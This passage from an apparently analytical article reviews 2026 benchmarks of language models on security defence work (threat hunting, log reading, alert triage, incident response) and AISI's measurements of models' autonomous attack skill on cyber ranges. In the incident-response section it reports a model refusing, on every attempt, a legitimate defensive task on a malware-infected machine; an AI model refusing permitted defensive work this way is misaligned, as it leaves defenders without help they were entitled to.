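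The techniques column is the closest to what a quiz on ATT&CK tests. GPT-5.1 on medium effort had the highest techniques score but wrote clearly worse rules than GPT-5. GPT-5-Mini scored a third as high as GPT-5.1 on techniques but wrote rules of nearly the same quality. Across all 16 configurations, techniques scores and rule quality correlate at about 0.5, so knowledge of ATT&CK is at best a moderate guide to which models write good rules. This correlation is itself uncertain because nine of the configurations are versions of GPT-5 with different settings.

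Chakraborty and colleagues also tested their five models without the tools for finding and reading threat reports. Total scores fell by 8 to 15 points, which the researchers take as proof that the reports are essential for good rules. Most of the drop is automatic, though, because an agent that can't open a report loses all the points for finding one. Rule quality fell by only 1 to 7 points, and for Claude Opus 4.6, the points for finding reports account for the whole drop in its total.

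The task descriptions probably explain why the reports mattered so little. One describes a rule that detects scheduled tasks "by monitoring for shell commands piped to at", which is already most of what an analyst would have to find in the report. The agent is also told from the start which attack to look for, unlike an investigator searching a database for an unknown intruder. CTI-REALM is therefore a better test of writing queries than of reading threat intelligence.

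Extra knowledge did help a weaker model. In another experiment on 25 of the tasks, GPT-5-Mini got notes by human experts with tips and templates for writing detection rules. Its score for techniques rose from 22 to 44 per cent and its rule quality from 29 to 35, but GPT-5 on medium effort still reached 50. The notes closed a third of the gap in total score between the two models.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 per cent in total, but no human analysts took the test, so the score doesn't show how much of a rule writer's job the model can do. The scoring can also be too strict. A returned log entry counts as correct only if its fields match fixed patterns, so a query that combines several events into one summary line could catch the attack and still get no credit.

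Scores varied more with the type of system than with the choice among the leading models. The 16 configurations averaged 59 per cent on Linux, 52 on Kubernetes and 28 in the cloud, where the agent has to connect sign-in records with changes in other logs. All eight cloud tasks are rated hard, while many of the Linux tasks involve a single command, so it isn't clear whether cloud logs are harder to work with or the attacks were more complicated.

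## Finding an attack in logs

In CTI-REALM, the agent knows from the start which attack to look for. Real investigators often get this kind of help. If a colleague asks which account opened the malicious attachment, the investigator already knows that there was an attack, that it came by e-mail and that the answer is an account name. The investigator can stop as soon as the account turns up. Threat hunting, the search for intruders that no alert has revealed, is harder. The hunter has only a database of logs and must decide what would look suspicious, how it differs from an administrator's normal work, and when to stop.

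Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench tests the first kind of investigation by asking an agent questions about an attack. The Cyber Defense Benchmark, from the security company Simbian, tests the second kind by giving the agent a database but no question. The best model earned about 61 per cent of the available credit on Microsoft's test. On Simbian's, the best model found about 4 or 46 per cent of the attack, depending on the counting method.

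### A path through the alerts

For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used to demonstrate security products. Each attack copies a real one, such as a ransomware campaign from 2021. The shortest took 11 minutes and the longest more than five days. The company's logs fill 57 tables with 8 to 139 columns each, and the agent gets no description of them.

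The researchers generated the questions from a graph of each attack:

1. They linked every alert to the accounts, machines, files and other items that it names.
2. They picked two alerts. The first alert and two of its items became the background to the question.
3. A language model wrote a question whose answer is an item named in the second alert.
4. The shortest path through the graph became the reference solution.

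This gave 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test. The agent writes database queries and reads the results, with up to 25 steps to reach an answer. In one example, it has to find an account's security identifier. The reference solution looks up the user's ID and uses it to find the identifier. GPT-4o took a longer route, from the sign-in log through two sets of e-mail records, and still got the right answer.

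A correct answer earns 1 point. If the answer is wrong, the marker checks whether it mentions earlier findings from the reference path. The last finding before the answer earns 0.4, the one before that 0.4² = 0.16, and the next 0.064, so partial credit always totals less than 0.67. Microsoft (2025) describes this as a reward for each investigative action, but the marker reads only the submitted answer. An agent with a wrong answer gets nothing if it found the reference path but didn't mention it, or if it got halfway along a different path.

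### From 0.37 to 0.61

The first 13 models that Wu and colleagues tested had an average reward of 0.249, and the best, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 0.368. The version published at a 2026 machine-learning conference adds six models. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.085 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |
| o4-mini | 0.368 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
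| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning effort) | 0.582 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |

Claude Opus 4.5's average reward of 0.606 includes partial credit, so it answered at most 60.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and probably fewer. Its reward ranged from 0.49 on one attack to 0.83 on another, and with only eight attacks, a different selection could change the average noticeably. The study includes no model released in 2026, so the best current models would probably score higher.

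Reasoning effort also makes a large difference. SC Media reported that GPT-5 scored 56.2 per cent on high effort and 37.5 per cent on low. The effort setting doesn't change which facts about security the model learned in training, so a lack of facts can't explain the 19-point gap.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from handling the database. Across models, the share of queries that ran successfully correlated with the reward at 0.86. This doesn't prove that bad queries caused the low scores, since stronger models tend to be better at everything. But when Wu and colleagues added notes on using the alert tables as a guide, GPT-4o-mini's reward rose from 0.165 to 0.290, higher than the 0.260 that the larger GPT-4o got without the notes.

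The alert tables matter because they contain the results of other security software that has already done part of the investigation. Wu and colleagues measured the tables' effect by giving GPT-4o different parts of the database. They also compared logs covering only the time of the attack with the full 44 days of logs.

| Tables the agent could search | Time of the attack | All 44 days |
|---|---|---|
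| Alerts and other logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Other logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

GPT-4o did far better when it could search only the alerts, because the researchers built the questions from them. An agent can therefore earn much of the credit by finding the right row in a list of events that other software has already flagged as suspicious. Without the alerts, the reward fell by 18 per cent with the shorter logs and 26 per cent with the full ones. Adding weeks of irrelevant logs reduced the reward less, probably because many questions give the time of the event.

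### Near the top of a guided test

Models from 2026 have done much better on another guided test. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a public competition run by Splunk, which makes log-search software. The questions cover a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 per cent of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4 and GPT-5.5 81.0.

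These scores are as high as those on multiple-choice exams, but the agents had a lot of help. For 23 of the 31 questions, they received findings from earlier questions. After a wrong answer, they also got a hint, with some points deducted for the hint. Kassianik and colleagues describe the task as closer to follow-up analysis than to reconstructing an incident from nothing.

The models may also have seen the answers in training, because the competition dates from 2017 and is public. Kassianik and colleagues blocked web pages that discuss the solutions, but some models could still answer a substantial share of the questions without any tools. The 93.9 per cent is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well Claude Opus 4.8 would do on a new case of the same difficulty.

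A larger budget didn't help much on this test. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent, although the model made almost 500 more tool calls. It made over 4,900 calls in total, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 603. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.5's score by 0.4 points, far less than it raised GPT-5's score on ExCyTIn-Bench. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that choosing the right searches matters more than running many of them.

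### Reading logs without searching them

An agent that fails to find an attack may have searched badly, or it may have seen the evidence and misread it. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, June 2026) removes the need to search. It puts logs from Linux and Windows machines directly into the prompt, usually 400 lines at a time, and asks the model what they show. The benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios, 15 of them harmless. About half come from the researchers' own virtual machines and the rest from OpTC, a large public collection of logs made for the US defence research agency DARPA.

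One task is to decide whether the logs show any attack. Each of the other three is to find one kind of activity: moving to another machine (lateral movement), setting up a way to get back in later (persistence), or stealing data (exfiltration). Each cell in the table gives the number of attacks found in the OpTC logs, followed by the number of false alarms.

| Model | Attack or harmless | Lateral movement | Persistence | Exfiltration |
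|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5; 12 | 1 of 19; 3 | 3 of 4; 3 | 2 of 2; 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5; 12 | 3 of 19; 12 | 3 of 4; 7 | 2 of 2; 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5; 24 | 1 of 19; 15 | 2 of 4; 18 | 2 of 2; 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5; 115 | 7 of 19; 30 | 3 of 4; 22 | 2 of 2; 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5; 116 | 6 of 19; 33 | 4 of 4; 34 | 2 of 2; 22 |

All five models found every attack in the first task, but a model could do this by flagging most of the logs. A model gets credit for an attack if it flags any block of lines in that scenario, and each scenario has at least three blocks. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of the 145 harmless blocks, or 80 per cent. A program that flagged 80 per cent of blocks at random would find all five attacks 99 per cent of the time, so Gemini's perfect score is no evidence that it could tell attacks from normal activity. GPT-5 evidently could, because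 it flagged only 8 per cent of the harmless blocks, and random flagging at that rate would find all five attacks about once in 200 tries.

Because logs contain so many lines, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real finds. On lateral movement, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of 61,121 lines, which meant 30 false alarms for 7 real finds. Those lines cover a little over eight minutes of activity. A real team would send the model only the logs around an alert, so it would raise fewer false alarms than if it read everything, but about four in five of its findings would still be wrong.

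Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files or tasks. One was a scheduled task called *clear_logs*, which Gemini 2.5 Pro called the "most damning evidence". Attackers do delete logs to hide their tracks, a fact that a model could learn from security exam material. But administrators also delete old logs to save space, and telling the two apart takes evidence about who set up the task and what else happened on the machine. The researchers found that different security teams might reasonably label four of these cases differently.

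The sample is small. Except for lateral movement in OpTC, each task has at most five attacks in each half of the benchmark. The prompt also had a large effect. A more detailed version that described typical attacker behaviour and common harmless causes raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score on exfiltration from 0.12 to 0.62. The researchers had refined that prompt using false alarms from some of the same scenarios, so part of the gain may not carry over to new logs. All five models tested are from 2025.

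### Evidence already put together

*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) makes the task easier still in one respect, by gathering the evidence for each question and linking the matching records from the operating system, the application and the network. The model has to decide how far the attack got, choosing among preparation, execution, result and a fourth label for cases where the evidence is insufficient.

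For example, the application log may record a request containing a command to print the server's password file, followed by the code for a successful web request. The code shows that the server replied, but the command may never have run. A record from the operating system can show that it ran. The attack has reached the result stage only if the reply contained lines from the file, which the network log can show.

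The best of eight models got 44.4 per cent right on 216 cases spread evenly over the four labels. Correcting for blind guessing reduces this to 26 per cent. The format is close to a multiple-choice exam and requires no searching, so a lack of options or bad database queries can't explain the low score. Some of the errors may come from the labels, because a model can identify what happened correctly but draw the line between execution and result in a different place.

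Wang and colleagues also compared the models' reasoning with a reference explanation that people had checked. Some correct labels came with faulty reasoning, and the researchers conclude that accuracy alone can overstate what a model can do. This applies even to a task with real logs. An analyst who has to justify cutting off a server needs the correct label and the records that support it.

### A hundred thousand records and no question

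*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests investigation with far less guidance. It combines recordings of 106 attack procedures from a public collection into simulated campaigns, with the times shifted and the names changed so that a model can't simply recognise a recording. Each campaign is a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The agent queries the database and has to submit the exact time of every malicious event.

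According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the agent also gets a threat briefing. But no one asks it about a particular account or file, or tells it how many malicious events there are. It can make up to 50 queries.

Chona and colleagues ran five models on 26 campaigns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best and flagged an average of 3.8 per cent of the malicious events. No model found all the malicious events in any run. The researchers set a pass mark of 50 per cent recall on every ATT&CK tactic, which they consider the minimum for letting a model work in a SOC without supervision. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50 per cent on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5) didn't reach it on any tactic.

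### Four per cent and forty-six per cent

Simbian reported a very different figure when it announced the benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.6 finding an average of 46 per cent of the attack evidence per tactic. The announcement covers 11 models, compared with five in the paper. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* lists Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek 3.2 among the additions.

The 3.8 per cent in the paper and the 46 per cent are both for Claude Opus 4.6, so the larger set of models doesn't explain the difference. Black Hat MEA reports that in the 11-model run, Opus 4.6 flagged 4.49 per cent of the events and had a coverage score of 0.46. The 4.49 per cent corresponds to the paper's 3.8 per cent, and the small difference probably comes from additional runs. The 46 per cent is the coverage score, a different measure of the same performance.

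The two can differ so much because an average over tactics gives a tactic with ten events the same weight as one with a thousand. Suppose an attack has two tactics, and the agent finds 9 of 10 events in the first and 20 of 1,000 in the second. Its recall is 90 per cent on the first and 2 per cent on the second, which average 46 per cent. But it has found only 29 of 1,010 events, or 2.9 per cent. Something similar must have happened in Simbian's test if the coverage score is a plain average of recall by tactic, as the announcement suggests.

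To pass, a model needed 50 per cent on each tactic separately, and in the paper Claude Opus 4.6 fell short on 8 of 13. MSSP Alert writes that a model needed 50 per cent to pass, which makes it sound as if Claude Opus 4.6 failed by only four points.

For most purposes, the average per tactic is closer to what a SOC needs. Suppose an intruder's script reads 600 files and each read creates a log record. An analyst who finds one of these records can see which script ran, on which machine and under which account, and can then stop it. The other 599 records add little, but missing them would leave the analyst with 0.2 per cent recall. An analyst who finds one such record for every stage of the attack may have done most of the job.

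Even so, 46 per cent is not a good result. It is an average, so the model may have found almost nothing for some tactics, and Simbian says every model missed entire categories of attack. A team that overlooks how an intruder plans to get back in may clean up the infected machines and have to start again a week later.

### How much the benchmark can show

Ambuj Kumar, one of the paper's three authors, is chief executive of Simbian, which sells an automated SOC product. Simbian says a model needs extra software of this kind around it to defend a network. In its announcement, the company claims its own system is 95 per cent accurate at customers' sites, but gives no benchmark score for it. Accuracy at customers' sites isn't comparable with recall on simulated campaigns. If 95 per cent of alerts are harmless, a system that calls every alert harmless is 95 per cent accurate but finds no attacks.

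The company's interest doesn't make the low scores wrong, but its method of labelling the events is a more basic problem. The correct answers come from Sigma rules, detection rules in a format that many security products can use. A simple program could therefore find nearly all the events labelled malicious by applying the same rules to the database. An agent would get no credit for spotting a malicious event that the rules miss, although finding such events is a main reason for threat hunting. The test partly measures how well a model can reproduce a set of rules that it can't see.

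The limit of 50 queries may also lower the scores, since a person could search the database for days. But it can't fully explain them, because Simbian found that some models stopped before using all their queries, treating the investigation as finished. Asking a question would have prevented some of these early stops by giving the agent a clear end point, such as naming an account.

The scaffold was a basic loop of queries and results, and better instructions could well improve performance. On ExCyTIn-Bench, three worked examples raised GPT-4o's reward from 0.26 to 0.35. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, found three times as many events as Gemini 3 Flash, but it cost $17.98 per run instead of $0.19.

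### How much a question helps

Claude Opus 4.5 earned 0.606 on ExCyTIn-Bench, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8 per cent of events on the Cyber Defense Benchmark. The question doesn't account for the whole difference, because most of the gap disappears when Opus 4.6 is scored by its average per tactic, which is 46 per cent. Neither comparison is fair, because a reward for naming one item and a share of events found measure different things.

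The search budget doesn't explain the lower scores either, since agents had up to 50 queries on Simbian's test and only 25 steps on Microsoft's. A better experiment would give the same model the same logs twice, once with a question and once without, and count how many stages of the attack it found each time. Wu and colleagues came closest to this when they removed the alerts, but they kept the question.

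A question still very likely makes the work easier. From it, the agent learns that something happened, often when, and what a finished answer looks like. In an unguided search, the agent has to work these things out itself, and an early mistake can misdirect all its later queries. A high score on guided questions is therefore good evidence that a model can help an analyst who already has a lead, but much weaker evidence that it can find an intruder alone.

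### The missing exam

Chona and colleagues contrast their results with models' strong performance on tests of security knowledge. But neither they nor Wu and colleagues gave their models such a test, so the contrast relies on scores from other studies, which used different prompts and settings.

GPT-5 scored 97.5 per cent on CyberMetric80 in the study by Keppler and colleagues. In Simbian's 11-model run, it flagged 2.24 per cent of the malicious events and had a coverage score of 0.17. Its question score is about 95 points higher than the first of these task results and about 80 points higher than the second, but as in CAIBench, there is no human baseline for judging the gap.

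Qwen3-32B scored one point higher than GPT-5 on CyberMetric in CAIBench. On ExCyTIn-Bench, however, Qwen3-32B scored only 0.182, while GPT-5 scored 0.375 on low effort and 0.562 on high. GPT-5 therefore earned at least twice the reward, which extends the pattern from Cybench to investigations.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same score on CyberMetric80, and Gemini scored six points higher on the Cisco exams. In AuditBench, GPT-5 flagged 8 per cent of the harmless blocks of OpTC logs and Gemini flagged 80 per cent. Part of the difference is that Gemini flags logs more readily, since it also found more of the real lateral movement, and prompting it to be stricter might narrow the gap. But a team that chose Gemini for its exam results would have had nearly ten times more false alarms to check than with GPT-5.

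## Alert triage and incident response

In triage, a security operations center (SOC) first decides whether to close an alert or escalate it to someone who will investigate further. A needless escalation wastes a colleague's time. Closing an alert about a real attack is worse, because often nobody looks at it again. A multiple-choice score doesn't distinguish between these two errors or reflect how rare real attacks are.

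### Why most escalations can be wrong

Suppose a security operations centre receives 100,000 alerts, of which 100 are real attacks. A triage system classifies 95 per cent of both the attacks and the harmless alerts correctly. It escalates 95 of the attacks, but also 5 per cent of the 99,900 harmless alerts, which is 4,995. Only 95 of its 5,090 escalations, or 1.9 per cent, are real attacks.

If a share *p* of alerts is real, and the system escalates a share *r* of the real ones and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then the share of its escalations that are real is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, that share depends mostly on *f*. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would raise it only from 1.9 to 2.0 per cent. For half of the escalations to be real, the system could wrongly escalate only about one harmless alert in 1,000.

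A system like this could still be useful, since analysts would have 5,090 alerts to read instead of 100,000. But if it could lock user accounts on its own, it would lock about 53 harmless accounts for every account used by an attacker.

Every question on a multiple-choice exam has a right option, and every wrong answer counts the same, so a SOC can't tell from a score of 95 per cent whether the model would tend to miss attacks or raise false alarms.

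The right balance depends on the loss from each kind of error. If a missed attack causes a loss of *M* and a needless check causes a loss of *F*, escalating an alert is worthwhile when its probability *q* of being real satisfies *qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*. If *M* is 1,000 times *F*, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, the same as the average alert's probability of being real here. The system should then close only alerts that seem less likely than average to be real.

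### One alert and a live log system

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured both kinds of error with a test called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network, including an attack, through Wazuh, a program that collects logs and raises alerts. The agent gets one alert and must search the surrounding logs itself, then escalate the alert or close it. Agents also have to search in ExCyTIn-Bench, but its questions already imply that something happened.

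The test has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to the attack. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and had the same search tools. They differed in how they organised the work:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides.
- ReAct makes up to five and uses each result to choose the next search.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority decision.
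- Self-Refine criticises its own decision and may change it.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes and answers checking questions before settling on a decision.

The table also includes AIDA, an agent that Tsegai and colleagues designed after studying the other five. Some of the counts are calculated from their published rates.

| Approach | Attacks missed, of 225 | Share missed | False alarms, of 1,022 |
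|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 40.4% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 51.1% | 65 |
| ReAct | 116 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 54.2% | 3 |
| CoVe | 158 | 70.2% | 69 |
| AIDA | 7 | 3.1% | 12 |

GPT-4.1's question score would be the same in every row, but the share of attacks it missed ranges from 3 to 70 per cent. For 199 of the 225 attacks, at least one of the first five approaches led the model to escalate, so it had enough knowledge to recognise most of them under some approach. Using more text per alert didn't help by itself. CoVe used over six times as much as Direct-Prompt and missed the most attacks.

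### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

The agents tended to treat an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless, though it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. ReAct closed 98.6 per cent of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did. About a third of all missed attacks came from investigations that found no records.

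This habit is easy to overlook because it usually gives the right answer. Across the five approaches, investigations without any records ended in 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. If real attacks were as rare as in the earlier example, nearly all of the closures would be correct.

Reviewing decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine made most of its changes without new evidence, by reinterpreting the same records. The agents also put no more work into closing an alert than into escalating it, although nobody checks a decision to close.

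AIDA splits the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a decision, and a second challenges that decision without seeing the reasoning behind it. A third, the Judge, either decides or asks for more evidence. It needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to escalate it.

The debate between agents probably didn't reduce the misses, though. On a subset of 300 alerts with 54 attacks, the first agent alone caught 50 attacks and raised 5 false alarms. The full system also caught 50, with 1 false alarm, and used over five times as much text. The first agent's instructions may matter more. They include a warning that for scans, the alert itself is often the only evidence, and that finding nothing else doesn't make the alert harmless. Tsegai and colleagues tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording.

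### How far the triage result carries

That advice about scans suits this test unusually well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for web-server errors, which fired while the attacker was scanning a website. A program that escalated only alerts from these two rules would have caught those 220 alerts with no false alarms, beating AIDA. It would do much worse on a network where ordinary visitors trigger the same errors.

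AIDA missed all three alerts from a scan of the network's services and one of the two from an attacker gaining administrator rights. Those are too few alerts to estimate a miss rate, but an attacker gaining administrator rights is far more urgent than a website scan. The simpler approaches may have failed less badly than the table suggests. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from one type of website scan, and a SOC might need only one of those 86 to start investigating.

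The results on a second recording from the same collection, with a more varied attack, are somewhat reassuring. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and wrongly flagged 2 of the 317 harmless ones.

The high share of attacks in the test also inflates the results. About 18 per cent of the alerts in the main test were real, and 95 per cent of the alerts AIDA escalated were real. If one alert in 1,000 were real and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, only about 8 per cent of its escalations would be real.

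Some triage tests give the agent the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tests 11 models on 135 alerts, some real and some false, and provides a recording of network traffic with each one. A good score on this test doesn't show whether a model can decide what to look for in a company's logs.

The choice of model matters too. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 75.6 per cent on Siddiq and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, caught only 5 of the 54 attacks when it ran AIDA on the smaller set. It escalated a larger share of the harmless alerts than of the attacks, so picking alerts at random would have worked better. Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model of about the same size, caught 50 with one false alarm. Llama may have failed partly because it couldn't follow AIDA's procedure, which multiple-choice questions don't test either.

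### Ten machines after a break-in

Once a SOC has confirmed an attack, someone has to find everything the intruder left behind and remove it. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this stage using ten cloud machines that the researchers broke into themselves. The agent gets a read-only copy of the machine's disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It writes reports on the intrusion and the machine's weaknesses, and a repair plan. It doesn't carry out the repair, so the test can't show whether the plan would work.

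Only 30 to 40 per cent of the attacker's actions could trigger alerts. On one machine, the attacker got in through a Redis database that was open to the internet without a password. The two alerts covered a remote command session and its network connection, but not the login key, scheduled job or start-up script that the attacker had also planted. If a defender ended the session but left the key, the attacker could log straight back in.

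The benchmark covers 52 capability items, such as finding a tampered login key or working out how the attacker got in. Wang and colleagues divided these into 280 checkpoints across the ten machines. Each checkpoint is worth up to 3 points for detection (finding the problem, giving evidence and identifying its cause) and up to 2 for planning (proposing the right step and making the fix complete).

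Twenty-three models were tested in the same scaffold, and the table gives percentages for seven of them. The last two columns show how well each model detected traces such as malicious files and processes, and how well it detected persistence (ways for an attacker to get back in).

| Model | Detection | Planning | Files, processes and connections | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 67.8 |
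| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 58.0 | 86.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0 | 54.3 | 84.1 | 79.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3 | 59.2 | 84.1 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 36.0 | 78.4 | 71.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 72.8 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8 | 31.5 | 65.2 | 48.7 |

No model found and fixed everything on any machine. Claude Opus 4.7's averages leave out one machine, infected with a self-spreading program, because the model refused the task on every attempt, which would have left a defender with no report. Counting that machine as zero would lower its averages to 71.1 and 59.1.

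All 23 models did worse at planning than at detection. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are one point apart on detection but 25 points apart on planning, so a test of detection alone would have made them look nearly equal.

### The steps that agents left out

The agents' plans usually began well, with stopping the malicious program or deleting the planted file, but they left out changing the stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's connection, or checking that the company's own service still worked after the cleanup. During the investigation, agents followed the alerts and rarely searched the rest of the disk, so they missed many ways the attacker could get back in.

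Results on the machine with the Log4j vulnerability show that detecting a problem guarantees little about a model's ability to plan the repair. Log4j is a logging component with a well-known flaw from 2021, and every model scored at least 72 per cent on detection on this machine. GPT-5.5 had the highest detection score, 96.5 per cent, but scored only 33.3 per cent for its repair plan. A plan that took the right first step at every checkpoint but never finished the repair would have scored 50 per cent.

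Wang and colleagues also gave agents a written procedure based on how an incident-response team works. It described how to investigate and organise a repair but contained no facts about the ten machines. GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine rose from 26 to 83 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence rose from 68 to 88 per cent. The models could evidently carry out many of these steps but didn't do so without a reminder. Some of the gain may come from the procedure's report templates, which could have helped agents cover what the graders were looking for.

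The procedure didn't always help. GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one machine and 11 on another. Wang and colleagues suspect the model stopped looking once it reached the end of the listed categories.

Three language models graded the reports. A security expert who marked a sample without seeing their scores differed from them by 0.15 points on average, so the grading seems fairly sound. A conventional disk scanner gives a lower reference point, but there is no score for human responders. The scanner scored 43.6 per cent on malicious files, processes and connections, and 2.1 per cent on persistence, so even the weaker agents seem useful as a second check.

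### What analysts already use models for

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC workers at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Almost all found models helpful for summarising threat reports, and many also valued help with unfamiliar logs and tools. One had to read a log from a Cisco wireless controller, a device they didn't know, and gave the model the manual and then the log. Another interviewee's team tested models for writing incident reports and later put them into regular use.

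Alert triage and incident response depend heavily on general knowledge and on reading supplied text. The analyst has already chosen the log, knows the company, and can check an explanation before acting on it. Thurner and colleagues also cite a study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one SOC asked a language model over ten months. In 31 per cent of the questions, the analyst wanted help understanding a command. Security exams test similar knowledge, so a good multiple-choice score is reasonable evidence that a model can help here. Analysts still need to check summaries, because models listed many wrong vulnerabilities when Mezzi and colleagues gave them full-length reports.

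Most of the interviewees didn't want models to make the core decisions in detection and incident analysis. One described a model that kept flagging the company's backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. Data theft can look like this, but the model didn't have the backup schedule. No exam could have tested for that, because the schedule is a fact about one company. About half of the interviewees blamed unreliable answers on missing context of this kind.

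The interviews record opinions, and some predate the current models. The interviewees also didn't all agree. One large company had already automated part of its response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when an account logs in from two distant places within too short a time. Another analyst argued that wrongly locking an account does little harm, since an administrator can unlock it the next day.

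They worried most about over-reliance, in which analysts get used to good answers, stop checking, and miss an attack. Most therefore wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. This makes sense if missing an attack is far worse than making an extra check, but it can quickly bring back the work the model was supposed to remove. In the example with 100,000 alerts, a system that caught 99 attacks instead of 95 by wrongly escalating 10 per cent of the harmless alerts would give analysts about 5,000 more alerts to read, or roughly 1,250 for each extra attack caught.

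## Attack skills of frontier models in 2026 and what question scores showed

Models still made many mistakes in defensive work in 2026, but they became much better at attacking. Some of the best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, often before their release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, answered 76 of the 80 questions on CyberMetric80 correctly, perhaps partly because GPT-3.5 wrote the questions. Whatever the reason, scores on this test were near their ceiling before models had much attack skill to measure.

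### Thirty-two steps through a company network

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6.

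A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. It finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be luck. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

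The test networks were weakly defended. The models started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore says it can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### From sixteen minutes to eight hours

AISI also uses a set of shorter, self-contained attack tasks to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

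In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubles every 8 months, which means it grows by a factor of 2.8 per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 per year. Leaving out any single model keeps the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI puts the doubling time for software tasks at a similar 4.2 months, using data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering.

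Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six AISI tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Eight hours is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, which would have grown to only about 40 minutes by April 2026 at one doubling every 4.7 months.

Six long tasks are weak evidence for a trend, and AISI has few human timings for them. More than half of the task lengths in the whole set are expert estimates. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. This task-based test is therefore also close to saturation.

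The short tasks also no longer separate models well. According to UC Today, a technology news site, Mythos Preview solved over 85 per cent of the tasks at AISI's "Apprentice" level, about the same as GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3. The Last Ones clearly separated Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6. Similarly, AISI found that a model that anyone can download matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only matched Opus 4.5, which is three months older, on the ranges.

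### Passing single tasks and failing to chain them

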